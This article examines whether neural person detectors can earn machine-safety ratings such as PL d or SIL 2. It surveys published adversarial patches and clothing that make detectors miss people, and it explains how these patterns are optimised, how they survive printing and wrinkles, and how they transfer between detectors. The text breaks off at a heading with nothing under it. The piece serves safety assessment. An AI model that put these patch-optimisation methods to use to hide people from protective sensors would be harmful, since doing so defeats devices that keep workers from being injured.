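# Adversarial patches, distribution shift and the safety certification of neural person detectors

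## Person detectors and the safety ratings they would have to meet

A person detector is a neural network that marks the people in a camera image with boxes, each with a confidence score. Driver assistance and video surveillance systems already use such networks. Researchers and manufacturers now propose them as safety devices for industrial robots and other machines, where they would slow or stop a dangerous movement as soon as somebody comes near. Such a device needs a safety rating, a grade for how rarely its protection fails. The two usual scales are the Performance Levels (PL) of ISO 13849 and the Safety Integrity Levels (SIL) of IEC 61508. Engineers developed both scales around switches, valves and electronic circuits, which wear out or break at rates that manufacturers can estimate. A neural network can run on faultless hardware and still miss a worker because he is crouching, wears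 an unfamiliar suit or has a shirt with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to make a neural network err.

Interest in such detectors comes from the drawbacks of existing protection. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS point out that factories keep people safe with light barriers and cages, and often run their robots much more slowly than the technology allows. The team wants a robot arm that keeps working when a driverless transport vehicle passes but stops when a person does. A light barrier cannot easily tell the two apart, since both interrupt the beam.

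### From camera image to stop signal

In the Fraunhofer installation, a robot arm stands in the middle of a production hall, with people working around it. Three ceiling cameras record colour and depth images from different angles, so a person hidden from one camera by a pillar or machine may still appear in images from the other two.

The neural network receives each image as a grid of numbers, with one set for each pixel. It passes these numbers through many layers of weighted sums, whose weights it learned from pictures in which human annotators had drawn a box around every person. It outputs many candidate boxes, each with a position, a width and height, a label such as "person" or "vehicle", and a score between 0 and 1. The score is learned in training and need not be a probability, so only testing can show whether boxes that score 0.9 are correct nine times in ten.

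Two filters follow. The first discards every box whose score lies below a fixed value, the confidence threshold. The second removes duplicates, because a network usually produces several boxes for the same body. It keeps the box with the highest score and deletes others that largely cover the same area. (Two workers who stand one behind the other can lose a box in this step, which matters little if one box is enough to stop the robot.)

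The control system then applies a simple rule to the boxes. If a "person" box remains inside the monitored area, the system cuts the drive and applies the brakes, but if only a vehicle box remains, the robot carries on. A finer version of the rule slows the robot when a person enters an outer zone and stops it when they enter an inner one.

The chain also has to be fast. Kurzidem and colleagues assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, so if the arm stops half a second after the image is exposed, a worker walks 80 centimetres in the meantime. Designers have to place the edge of the zone at least that far out.

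### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Researchers test a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people drew by hand. The two rarely match exactly, so researchers measure their overlap, usually with intersection over union, which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the hand-drawn box around a worker is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 25 pixels to the right. The boxes share 15,000 pixels and cover 25,000 in total, so the overlap is 0.6. Many tests accept a box if the overlap is at least 0.5. If the detector's box were 40 pixels to the right, the overlap would be 0.43, and the same test would count both a missed person and a false detection.

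The first of these errors is a miss, where a person is present and the detector reports none at that place. The second is a false alarm. Test scores don't match safety exactly here, because a box 40 pixels off target would still stop the robot in most installations.

An invented example shows what the threshold does. Ten images each show one worker, and ten more show the same hall with nobody in it. The detector puts boxes on nine of the ten workers, with scores of 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.58, 0.45, 0.31 and 0.12. It also puts a "person" box on a coat stand or a stack of crates in four of the empty images, with scores of 0.66, 0.37, 0.22 and 0.18.

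| Confidence threshold | Workers found | Misses | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 of 10 | 5 | 0 of 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 of 10 | 4 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.3 | 8 of 10 | 2 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.1 | 9 of 10 | 1 | 4 of 10 |

Each step in lowering the threshold lets the detector find more workers but also makes it stop the robot unnecessarily more often. No threshold would detect the tenth worker, because the network produced no candidate box for that person.

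Needless stops endanger nobody directly, but they limit how low the detection threshold can be set in practice. A camera taking ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If one in 10,000 images with no person in them caused a false alarm, and a single false alarm were enough to stop the robot, it would stop needlessly three or four times an hour. After a week of this, an operator will look for a way to switch the detector off or ask for a higher threshold.

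The Fraunhofer team tested the detector on a deliberately hard set of 2,520 images containing 7,532 hand-drawn person boxes. The detector missed 1,897 of them, or 25.18%. Many of the people were partly hidden and some were completely covered, so the figure does not estimate the miss rate during an ordinary work shift. The kinds of failure are more informative because they involve things that workers do. The team describes a person bending down to tie a shoe, a person behind a carried box that hid most of the body from the camera, and the risk that a fire protection suit makes a worker unrecognisable.

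### Average precision and attack success rate

Research papers usually report average precision (AP) rather than misses at a single threshold. AP is a score from 0 to 100% that combines missed people and false alarms over all thresholds. Precision is the share of boxes kept at a given threshold that mark a real person, and recall is the share of real people who have a box. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. AP is the precision averaged over recall from 0 to 100%.

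In the example, one goes down the list of thirteen boxes from the highest score and notes the precision each time a box matches another worker. For the first five workers it is 1. The sixth comes after one false alarm, so the precision is 6/7. For the next three it is 7/8, 8/10 and 9/13. The detector misses the tenth worker, who adds nothing to the sum. The sum is 8.22, and dividing by the ten workers gives an AP of 82%. Studies that cover several kinds of object average the AP over the kinds and call the result mean average precision, or mAP.

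AP is a good tool for comparing detectors, but three of its properties matter for safety. First, it depends only on the order of the boxes. If a change of camera halved every score in the example, the order and the AP of 82% would stay the same, but at a threshold of 0.5 the detector would miss all ten workers. Second, AP is the same whether the four workers with the weakest results are a random mixture or the only four who were kneeling. Kurzidem and colleagues warn that a network can have a high mAP and still contain systematic errors, and they recommend absolute counts of misses and false alarms instead. Third, AP gives equal weight to a worker beside the robot and one at the far wall.

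Studies of deliberate attacks use another measure, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of test images in which an attack makes the detector miss the person. Each study sets its own criterion for a miss. Suppose a detector finds the person in 180 of 200 images, but in only 60 of those 180 once the person holds a printed patch. If all 200 images are counted, the ASR is 70%, because the person goes undetected in 140 of them. If only the 180 images in which the detector had worked before are counted, it is 67%. The threshold affects the ASR much more. An attack that lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.4 succeeds at a threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.3. ASRs from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same threshold, required overlap and base for the percentage.

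### Safety functions and their grades

Machinery standards start with the injury a machine could cause. ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine safety, defines a safety function as a function of a machine whose failure can immediately increase the risk. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, uses this definition in its guidance. Stopping a robot arm when a person approaches is a safety function, but counting finished parts is not.

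A safety function covers the whole path from the triggering event to the safe state, through sensors, a logic unit and the elements that cut the power. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) lists what designers must document for each function, including the triggering event, the required reaction, the permitted response time and the operating modes in which it must be active. A person detector would supply only the sensing, or the sensing and part of the logic. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, however, software can itself be a safety component if its maker sells it separately to fulfil a safety function, so a detector without a camera could be covered on its own.

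The grade a safety function needs depends on the hazard. ISO (2023) does not set the grade for a given application, and designers derive it from a risk assessment. *Safety of machinery* (2022), a guide by the German electrical and digital industry association ZVEI, lists the three questions in the standard's decision tree: whether the injury would be severe and irreversible, whether people are exposed often or for long periods, and whether they could still get out of the way. A robot that can cause severe injury and constantly has people near it needs PL d if they have a realistic chance of avoiding harm and PL e if they do not. In the draft that ZVEI used, that chance was ruled out for any movement faster than about one metre per second, which leaves less than a second to react.

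The grades correspond to bands of the dangerous failure rate (PFH), which is how often per hour the function fails in a way that leaves people unprotected. Failures that only stop the robot do not count. The table combines ZVEI's bands with the matching SILs from a handbook by IFA (2017), DGUV's institute for occupational safety. The last column converts each band's upper limit into years of continuous operation.

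| Performance Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Matching SIL | Average time between failures at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to under 10⁻⁴ | none | 1.1 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to under 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 114 years |
| e | under 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 1,140 years |

PL d and SIL 2 cover the same band, from one dangerous failure in ten million hours to one in a million. That is strict for a single machine, but in a fleet of 1,000 machines at the upper limit of PL d, one would lose its protection about every 42 days. The band applies to the complete function, so engineers add up the PFH values of the sensor, logic and power elements to check whether the total fits. The Fraunhofer team aimed only at PL b, two grades lower, and its detector's 25% miss rate did not meet even that limit without further processing.

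A grade requires more than a low PFH. ZVEI's other conditions include the structure of the circuit, its ability to detect its own faults, protection against a single cause disabling several channels at once, and measures against systematic failures.

### Random and systematic failures

Pepperl+Fuchs, a German sensor manufacturer, defines a random failure as one that occurs at a random time because hardware deteriorates. For example, a transistor may break down or a relay contact may weld shut. Engineers can't predict when a particular component will fail, but they can estimate the failure rate if enough components are in service, and PFH is calculated from such rates.

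A systematic failure comes from design, specification, manufacture or use, and it recurs whenever the triggering condition occurs. IFA explains that it can be removed only by changing its cause, such as the design or the operating instructions, and that even the lowest failure probabilities do not help if a designer has overlooked something fundamental. Its handbook describes two standard controllers that work in parallel so that one can take over from the other, but an overvoltage in their shared power supply can disable both. Systematic failures require a different kind of measure, which the standard analyses qualitatively and does not reduce to a number.

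Most misses by a person detector are systematic failures. With its weights fixed, a network gives practically the same output for the same image every time. If it overlooks a kneeling mechanic in a grey overall today, it will overlook him tomorrow in the same light and from the same angle, on every robot that runs the same software. A second camera with a copy of the same network helps if it has a better view, but it adds little if the network has never learned what a kneeling person looks like. Gaps in the training pictures then affect both cameras, just as the overvoltage affects both controllers in IFA's example. Kurzidem and colleagues likewise trace systematic errors to wrong assumptions and inadequate data. They use "random error" more loosely than machine builders do, to mean mistakes caused by noise in the data rather than by ageing hardware.

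The usual protection against systematic failures is a disciplined development process, which starts from a specification and checks each stage against the one before. ZVEI calls the specification of the safety requirements the most important document, because errors in it carry through to every later stage. Nobody can write a complete specification for a person detector, because no rule defines which arrangements of pixels show a human being. The Fraunhofer team concludes that the training data take the place of the specification, so a specification error may simply be a few hundred missing pictures of people lying down. DGUV notes that the software chapter of the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence.

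### Sensors that detect a body by physical effect

Protective sensors on today's machines detect objects without having to recognise people. A light curtain is a row of light beams between a transmitter and a receiver, and any opaque body that interrupts a beam switches the machine off. A laser scanner sends out a beam and measures the time until the reflection returns, as Machine Design's *New 3D Ultrasonic Sensor Technology Dramatically Reduces Costs and Improves Safety* describes. Light reflected from an object three metres away returns after 20 billionths of a second. The machine stops if anything inside the protected area, such as a leg or a bucket, reflects the beam.

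A camera can also work in this way. *Safety of machinery* (2022), a technical specification from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers devices in which a camera watches a known pattern and detects a body when it blocks part of that pattern. The device needs no information about the body's shape, thickness or surface, and the specification does not cover classifying the object. It still recommends independent expert review, and treats such devices as unsuitable for safety-related use without a high level of confidence.

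The drawback of this simplicity is that the sensors react to everything in their field and to nothing outside it. In *Sonair ADAR One 3D ultrasonic sensor is now safety-certified* (Wessling, 2026), Knut Sandven, chief executive of the Norwegian sensor maker Sonair, says that a flat laser scanner covers a single horizontal slice, usually at about leg height, and misses a person who leans in above it. Sandven sells a competing product, but the geometry of a flat scan supports his claim. His company's sensor sends out ultrasound and evaluates the echoes in three dimensions. Sound travels the three metres and back in about 17 milliseconds, and the echo depends on the object's size and how well it reflects sound.

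That sensor is a recent example of what a rating of PL d and SIL 2 consists of. *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026), issued by the certification company exida on 29 June 2026, describes the certified function as detecting persons, body parts or hazardous objects above a stated size in a protective zone and bringing the machine to a safe state. exida puts the dangerous hardware faults at 2,951 per billion hours of operation, of which the sensor's self-tests catch 2,801, about 95%. The remaining 150 give the PFH of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 15% of the limit for a complete PL d function. exida also attests that the manufacturer's design process met the requirements against systematic errors. Sandven says this rigour across the whole development is what really earns the certificate.

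The PFH therefore covers broken electronics. Makers of protective sensors use separate tests to demonstrate detection capability, which determines whether an intact sensor receives a strong enough echo from a person. For optical devices, these tests use physical test pieces of a given diameter, and Sandven says his company had to restate them in terms that make sense for sound. Test pieces work because the physical effect varies with a few known properties, such as size and reflectivity, so an engineer can test the worst case of each. Nobody has a comparable short list for a neural network, whose response to a worker can change with the worker's posture, the background or the print on a shirt.

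Some of the publicity goes further than the certificate. Automation World's *Sonair Launches Safety-Certified Sensor for Robots and Industrial Automation* reports the company's claims that its sensor is the first of its kind and has a failure rate "below" 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, whereas exida lists exactly that value. Pepperl+Fuchs also offers an ultrasonic system with outputs rated PL d, according to its product page *ultrasonic safety sensor*, so Sonair's sensor can at most be the first to sense in three dimensions. Sonair also maintains that no combination of cameras and AI currently offers a certified backstop of this kind, but the company has an alternative to sell, and exida's certificate does not address this claim.

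### What a benchmark score leaves open

A high AP on undisturbed images is evidence that the network can separate people from background in pictures like those of the test set, which any detector used near a robot must be able to do. A safety rating covers how often per hour the complete safety function leaves somebody unprotected, and the care taken over errors that no failure rate captures. Converting a share of missed images into an hourly frequency requires assumptions about how often people come near the robot and whether one miss makes the next more likely. AP also doesn't measure how the detector performs under conditions absent from the test set, such as a new hall, a dusty lens, a kneeling worker, or a patch worn deliberately to avoid detection. How far a detector's results on clean images can count towards PL d or SIL 2 depends on how much its misses increase under such conditions,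 and on which of those conditions the manufacturer has to foresee.

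## How printed patches and clothing make a detector miss a person

An adversarial patch can make a person detector miss someone without anyone tampering with the camera, wiring or software. The person carries or wears the pattern, and the camera records it. If the pattern lowers the score of every box around the person below the confidence threshold, the control system receives the same input as it would if the floor were empty.

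*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) described the first attack that used a printed object against a person detector, according to a survey by Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*. Earlier attacks on object detectors had concentrated on stop signs, which all have the same shape and colours and offer a fixed place for a sticker. People differ in build, clothes and posture and may turn their backs to the camera, so the attack needed a pattern that works on people in general.

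### Computing a pattern against a detector

The team, from KU Leuven in Belgium, chose YOLOv2, an early member of the YOLO family of detectors, which process an image in a single pass. YOLOv2 divides the image into a grid and proposes five boxes for each cell. An image of 416 by 416 pixels has a grid of 13 by 13 cells, which gives 845 candidate boxes. Each box has an object score, which estimates whether it contains an object, and a class score for each kind of object the network is trained to recognize, such as person, car or teddy bear.

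The computation starts with a square of random colours, which the computer pastes onto the people in a large set of photographs. The computer runs the detector, records the highest object score in each photograph, and works back through the layers to find how each pixel of the square contributed to that score. It then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats the cycle many times. Network training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights, which stay fixed here.

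The researchers minimise the highest score because of the threshold. If the best of 845 boxes falls below it, the other 844 do too, and the detector reports nobody. Two further terms keep the result usable outside the computer, so the complete objective is a weighted sum:

L = L_obj + α · L_nps + β · L_tv

L_obj is the highest object score. L_nps, the non-printability score, adds up how far each pixel's colour lies from the nearest colour that an ordinary printer can produce. It discourages colours such as a glowing green that would come out dull on paper. L_tv, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages fine speckle that a camera several metres away would blur into an even tone. The constants α and β weight these two terms.

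A real patch is also never held exactly as it was in the computer, so before each pasting the computer rotates the patch by a random angle, changes its size, brightness and contrast, and adds noise. Researchers call this expectation over transformation, because the objective becomes an average over these changes. Suppose pattern A lowers the score to 0.05 when held straight but leaves it at 0.85 when tilted, while pattern B lowers it to 0.25 in both positions. The averages are 0.45 and 0.25, so the calculation leads to pattern B. At a threshold of 0.5, pattern B would hide its carrier in both positions, and pattern A only when held straight.

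Thys and colleagues tested their patches on the INRIA collection of pedestrian photographs. They treated the boxes that YOLOv2 drew on the unaltered pictures as correct, so the detector's baseline is 100% by definition. At a threshold of 0.4, YOLOv2 still found 87.14% of the people when they wore a patch of random noise, but only 26.46% with a patch optimised to minimise the object score, an attack success rate of about 74%. The noise patch serves as a control, showing that covering part of the body accounts for about 13 percentage points of the loss and the computed pattern for the rest.

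Minimising only the "person" class score worked much less well, and the detector still found 77.58% of the people. It tends to make the network report a different object instead of none. One patch that minimised the product of both scores came to look like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 labelled it as one. Such a patch has less effect on a detector that was not trained to recognise teddy bears.

In these tests, a computer inserted the patch into stored pictures. The team also printed a patch about 40 centimetres square, held it in front of the body and filmed it. They reported that it worked quite well if held in the right position, but gave no success rate. They saw little danger in applications where nobody has a motive to attack the detector, such as fall detection for elderly people, but a real danger in surveillance for burglars.

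### From cardboard to cloth

A shirt wrinkles as its wearer walks, unlike a flat piece of cardboard. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured these wrinkles by filming people in T-shirts printed with a checkerboard and tracking how its corners moved. They then bent their pattern in the same ways while optimising it. They also measured how printing and filming changed a palette of colours, and included those changes in the optimisation in place of the printability term.

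The team attacked YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of the image and then classifies each one. An attack counted as successful in a video frame only if the detector missed the wearer but found the person in ordinary clothes beside them. This excluded frames in which the detector failed on the whole scene.

| Pattern on the T-shirt | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, worn and filmed | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, worn and filmed |
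|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Thys and colleagues | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| Optimised without wrinkles | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| Optimised with wrinkles | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

Modelling the wrinkles added about 20 percentage points to the attack's success rate in the filmed tests. The 18% in the first row does not contradict the KU Leuven results, because that method assumed a flat patch. The 57% may not apply to a safety device, because Xu and colleagues used a confidence threshold of 0.7, and with a lower one the detector would probably have found some of the wearers it missed.

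The shirt also had to face the camera. Its effect held up to an angle of about 20 degrees and dropped sharply at 30, where part of the print turned out of view. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem. Tiling the whole garment with one patch isn't enough, because the camera then sees pieces of several copies and no complete one. In a digital test, a single complete patch from the 2019 study lowered the AP of YOLOv2 from 100% to 35.2%, while random cut-outs from a tiled version lowered it only to 82.7%.

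The team at Tsinghua University therefore optimised a texture so that any piece cut from it would make the detector miss people. During optimisation, the computer repeatedly cut pieces at random positions from a basic tile whose opposite edges join, so that the pattern repeats without a seam. Random pieces of the finished texture lowered the AP to 36.2%, nearly the same as with the complete patch.

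A tailor sewed the printed cloth into dresses, T-shirts and skirts. Three people wore them and turned slowly in front of a camera two metres away, indoors and outdoors, which gave 192 frames for each garment. Hu and colleagues averaged the attack success rate over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, so the result depends less on the choice of any one threshold. The average was 89.3% for the dress, 77.1% for the T-shirt and 28.7% for the skirt, against 9.2% for clothing in random colours. The attack worked better when the camera saw more of the cloth. It almost always succeeded from the front and the back, and was weaker from the side.

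They also attacked three other detectors in filmed tests. The average ASR was 93.0% for Faster R-CNN, 85.5% for Mask R-CNN and 70.1% for YOLOv3, although they halved the size of the images for YOLOv3. Faster R-CNN had been harder to attack than YOLOv2 in the T-shirt study but was easier to attack here (93.0% against 74.3%), so the type of detector alone evidently doesn't determine how well it resists attack.

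### Camouflage optimised on a model of the body

The textures of 2022 were conspicuous, and much of the later work tries to make them look like ordinary clothes. In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) chose camouflage, whose irregular blotches look normal on a jacket, and optimised it on a three-dimensional computer model. Four of them also worked on the 2022 paper, where they considered such models too poor at reproducing the folds of real cloth.

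According to *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026), this design, called AdvCaT, forms its blotches from coloured control points scattered over the cloth, each of which sets the colour of the area around it. The optimisation moves the points until the detector's score falls. This can change the shapes and positions of the blotches, but the result always looks like camouflage.

Two later teams retested AdvCaT digitally and got very different results. Wang and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 73.6% on YOLOv5. Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured about 41% on YOLOv3 in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, using a virtual camera that looked down on the person at 40 to 70 degrees. They note that AdvCaT had worked well close to eye level. The measured success of the same clothing can thus vary widely with the detector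 and the camera position.

### Whole walks instead of single frames

Most of these studies count individual frames, but a robot usually needs to detect a person in only one frame to stop. Suppose clothing hides a worker in 95% of the frames in a 180-frame clip. The detector still finds the worker in nine frames. If a single detection triggers the stop, the attack fails as long as one of those nine frames comes early enough for the robot to stop in time.

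Zhou and colleagues optimised their clothing for this harder case in November 2025. They simulated a person walking in a shirt, trousers and a hat, with cloth that swings and folds like real fabric. Their objective covers the whole walk but gives the most weight to the frames where the detector is most confident, since the disguise is most likely to fail there.

The pattern was computed on YOLOv3 and then tested with a confidence threshold of 0.3. A box counted as a detection if its overlap with the person was at least 0.1, which favours the detector more than the usual 0.5. In simulated clips, YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 94.7% of frames on average, and in every frame of 73.6% of the clips.

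The researchers then had the garments printed and sewn. They filmed the wearer indoors and outdoors, from a steep downward angle at a height of 2.5 to 3 metres and a starting distance of 3 metres. This setup is closer to the ceiling cameras in the Fraunhofer hall than the eye-level tests are. The average share of missed frames was still 86.2%, but the share of clips without any detection fell to 39.6%.

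The paper gives the number of filmed clips as 200 in one place and 192 in another. Its supplement describes 48 clips for each of four versions of the outfit, which makes 192, and the results fit that total exactly.

| Version, worn and filmed | Frames missed on average | Clips without any detection |
|---|---|---|
| Complete outfit | 86.2% | 19 of 48 |
| Without the patterned hat | 61.7% | 6 of 48 |
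| Optimised for single frames | 71.3% | 2 of 48 |
| Optimised without cloth simulation | 56.6% | 1 of 48 |

Optimising for the whole walk raised the share of missed frames by only about 15 percentage points, but it increased the number of completely undetected walks from 2 to 19. With only 48 clips, the result is consistent with a true rate of undetected walks anywhere from about 27% to 54%. Each clip lasted about three seconds, long enough for a worker to cover about 4.8 metres at the 1.6 metres per second that Kurzidem and colleagues assume.

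A lower threshold would have helped the detector. In the 10% of frames where it was most confident, its score averaged 0.22 in the simulation and 0.52 in the filmed clips. Many of the filmed failures were therefore close to being detections, or were detections for a few frames.

The steep camera angle probably also accounts for some of the misses. The weakest of the four older attacks in the team's digital comparison succeeded in 7.3% of the frames at 40 degrees and in 52.5% at 70 degrees. YOLOv3 probably has trouble detecting people seen from above, whatever they wear, since the pattern itself is unlikely to have become seven times more effective. The comparison includes no ordinary clothing, so it does not show how much of the 86.2% is due to the printed pattern.

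### Patches against several parts of the detector

In April 2026, Yan, Hu and colleagues presented TriPatch in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*. TriPatch is a small patch whose objective has three terms, each aimed at a different stage of the detector. The first lowers the confidence scores, the second pushes the remaining boxes off the person so that they no longer overlap enough to count, and the third interferes with the filter that deletes duplicate boxes. The third term could not hide anyone by itself, because the filter always keeps the box with the highest score, but the attack became weaker whenever the team left out any of the three.

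In digital tests on the INRIA pictures, patches computed on the attacked detector itself lowered the AP to 7.42% for YOLOv8, 6.95% for YOLOv9 and 28.40% for Faster R-CNN. Patches optimized with the 2019 objective of Thys and colleagues still lowered it to 16.24% for YOLOv8 and 15.78% for YOLOv9. Seven years of progress in detection have evidently not removed the weakness that the first patch exploited. Natural-looking patches, made with a 2021 method that uses an image generator, left the AP of the same two detectors at around 25%, so making a patch look harmless weakens it somewhat.

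Yan and colleagues filmed volunteers wearing a printed patch 24 centimetres square. They placed the camera 0.5 to 1.5 metres away and up to 30 degrees to the side, and made 20 attempts at each combination of distance and angle. They describe the success rate as consistently high from the front and acceptable from the side. A ceiling camera in a production hall is usually farther away, so the patch occupies fewer pixels.

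### AdvTiles

Wang and colleagues published AdvTiles in August 2026. Like AdvCaT, it is camouflage for a shirt and trousers, but it consists of many small square tiles. A computer adjusts the blotches on each tile and chooses where each tile goes. Tiles can lie side by side only if the colours along their edges match, so the cloth looks continuous. The team expected the tiles to help when a fold or an arm covers part of the clothing, since each tile should help hide the wearer from the detector by itself.

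Researchers placed a three-dimensional model of a dressed person in front of 912 street scenes, which software had converted into sunny, rainy, dusk and night versions. They used 1,216 of the resulting 3,648 images for testing. YOLOv5 missed 97.5% of the simulated people wearing the adversarial pattern. Even without an attack, it missed 12.8% of those wearing ordinary camouflage with a random pattern.

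| Pattern, digital test on YOLOv5 by Wang and colleagues | ASR in its original form | ASR when repeated over the whole outfit |
|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues, 2019 | 12.6% | 62.1% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2022 | 39.1% | 96.9% |
| AdvCaT, 2023 | 73.6% | (already covers the outfit) |
| AdvTiles, 2026 | 97.5% | (already covers the outfit) |

The 2019 patch did no better than random camouflage in this test, in which the camera also saw the person from the side and from behind. The 2022 texture was meant to cover a garment, so the last column is the fairer comparison for it. There it performed about as well as AdvTiles, since the difference of 0.6 percentage points is within the variation between repeated runs. AdvTiles is therefore hardly any stronger than older patterns that cover the whole outfit. Its advance is that it achieves the same effect while looking like normal camouflage.

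In a separate series of digital tests, the ASR of AdvTiles fell from 95.9% at 3 metres to 60.8% at 9 metres, while that of random camouflage rose from 16.8% to 32.2%. At 9 metres, random camouflage would therefore have produced more than half of the attack's apparent success. The overall ASR of 97.5% is higher than any value in the distance series, so the two tests cannot have used the same mixture of images, and the overall figure describes favourable conditions better than average ones.

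The team also had the clothes made and filmed people wearing them indoors and outdoors. They report an ASR above 90% at most viewing angles around the body. The ASR was close to zero for ordinary camouflage and varied widely for AdvCaT. This is good evidence that the effect survives printing and sewing, though the walking distance and camera height in a factory may differ from those in the tests. Other groups had already designed such clothing to work against thermal cameras or detectors with added defences.

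The best-known number from the AdvTiles paper is an average attack success rate (ASR) of 86.2% over several detectors. The filmed result of Zhou and colleagues is also 86.2%, but the two are unrelated. The AdvTiles average comes from digital tests, and the paper does not specify which combinations of detectors it covers. This matters because an attack almost always works best on the network it was optimised against.

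### Transfer to detectors the attacker does not have

Computing any of these patterns requires the detector's weights, because the computer has to trace the score back to the pixels. Researchers call an attack that uses the weights a white-box attack. The weights of many YOLO versions are public, but a manufacturer of safety devices will usually keep its detector's weights secret. An attacker then has to compute the pattern on a public detector and hope that it also works on the manufacturer's. If it does, the pattern is said to transfer.

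Early attempts transferred poorly between detectors. Thys and colleagues wrote that their patches did not work well on completely different designs such as Faster R-CNN. In digital tests by Xu and colleagues, their T-shirt had success rates of 61% and 74% on the detectors it was made for, but only 10% and 13% when they swapped detectors, about the same as a patch of random noise in the KU Leuven test. Hu and colleagues also called the transfer of their 2022 texture "not very good".

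An attacker who has several detectors can optimise one pattern against all of them. Xu and colleagues did so with YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN. When they averaged the two objectives, the shirt's success rate was 60% on YOLOv2 but only 32% on Faster R-CNN, the harder target. When they gave more weight to whichever detector the pattern was fooling less at the time, the rates were 53% and 47%. A shared pattern is somewhat weaker against each detector than one optimised for that detector alone, and it helps against an unknown third detector only if that network resembles the other two.

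Recent patterns transfer much better. TriPatch was tested on all combinations of eight detectors, but the paper's description and its table labels conflict about which axis shows the attacked detector. The description is more plausible, because if the labels were right, patches made on the old YOLOv2 would defeat YOLOv9 far more thoroughly than patches made on YOLOv9 itself. If the description is right, patches made on the other seven detectors lowered YOLOv9's AP to between 14.83% and 25.68%, compared with 6.95% for its own patch. Faster R-CNN's AP fell to between 32.21% and 44.25%, compared with 28.40% for its own patch.

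The drop is clearer for AdvTiles because the results are success rates. A pattern computed on YOLOv8 had a 75.8% success rate on YOLOv5, about 22 percentage points less than a pattern made for YOLOv5. It reached 63.2% on YOLO26, a version from 2026, and 97.2% on FCOS, a detector of a different design. An attacker who guesses the wrong detector can lose anywhere from almost none to a third of the success rate, and cannot know the loss in advance.

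Several changes could explain the improvement since 2019. The newer patterns cover the whole body, which gives any network more to react to. Researchers now optimise them over many more positions, lighting conditions and folds, so the patterns are less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one network. Yan and colleagues also point to features that the YOLO versions share. Many of the newer tests stay within that family, whereas Xu and colleagues tested transfer between two very different designs.

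An attacker who lacks knowledge of the network could instead use some knowledge of the site. The method of Thys and colleagues needs no hand-drawn boxes, because the detector itself marks the people in any video. Somebody with footage of the site could therefore tailor a patch to that scene. Thys and colleagues presumed that such a patch would work better there than a general one, but they did not test this.

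Keeping a detector's weights secret therefore makes an attack less reliable but does not prevent it. However, these studies attacked only public research models, and several teams used versions trained on the same public image collection, COCO. None tested a detector that a manufacturer had trained on its own factory images. Such a detector might respond differently to the same clothes.

### Transformer-based detectors

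The detectors discussed so far combine information mainly from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Transformer-based detectors can also relate distant parts of an image directly to each other. This might help them resist patches, because the legs and head remain visible when the chest carries a misleading pattern, but it could also let a strong pattern affect more easily how they process distant parts of the image.

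Zhou and colleagues tested one such network, Deformable DETR, and four detectors of other designs. They computed the pattern for their outfit on YOLOv3 and tested it unchanged on the others. They also tested four older attacks digitally for comparison. The table gives the average share of frames in which each detector missed the person, for their outfit and two of the older patterns.

| Attacked detector | Outfit of Zhou and colleagues, digital | The same outfit, worn and filmed | Texture of Hu and colleagues, digital | AdvCaT, digital |
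|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.9% | 41.3% |
| YOLOv8 | 95.0% | 84.1% | 55.0% | 40.1% |
| YOLOX | 84.8% | 80.9% | 71.5% | 48.2% |
| SSD | 87.7% | 69.6% | 84.0% | 29.4% |
| Deformable DETR | 91.1% | 62.8% | 86.3% | 18.0% |

The transformer had no consistent advantage in the digital tests. Of the detectors tested, it missed people in the 2022 texture most often and people in AdvCaT least often. It did best in the filmed clips but still missed the wearer in 62.8% of the frames. SSD, an older detector without a transformer, missed the wearer in 69.6%, and the results for both varied by more than 20 percentage points around the average.

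Image size may explain part of the difference, because Deformable DETR received much larger images, with more detail, than the other networks. Size cannot explain all of it, since SSD received the smallest images and came second. All the figures for Deformable DETR are also transfer results, meaning the clothes were computed on a different network. An attacker who computed them on the transformer itself would probably do better, and testing that attack with worn clothing would measure the network's resistance more accurately.

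Wang and colleagues included two transformer-based detectors, Deformable DETR and Conditional DETR, among the ten in their transfer tests, but the success rates they single out in the text are for other designs. The TriPatch experiments involved no transformer. Manufacturers therefore have no good grounds yet to assume that switching to a transformer-based detector would protect against printed clothing.

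## Whether laboratory attacks work in real workplaces

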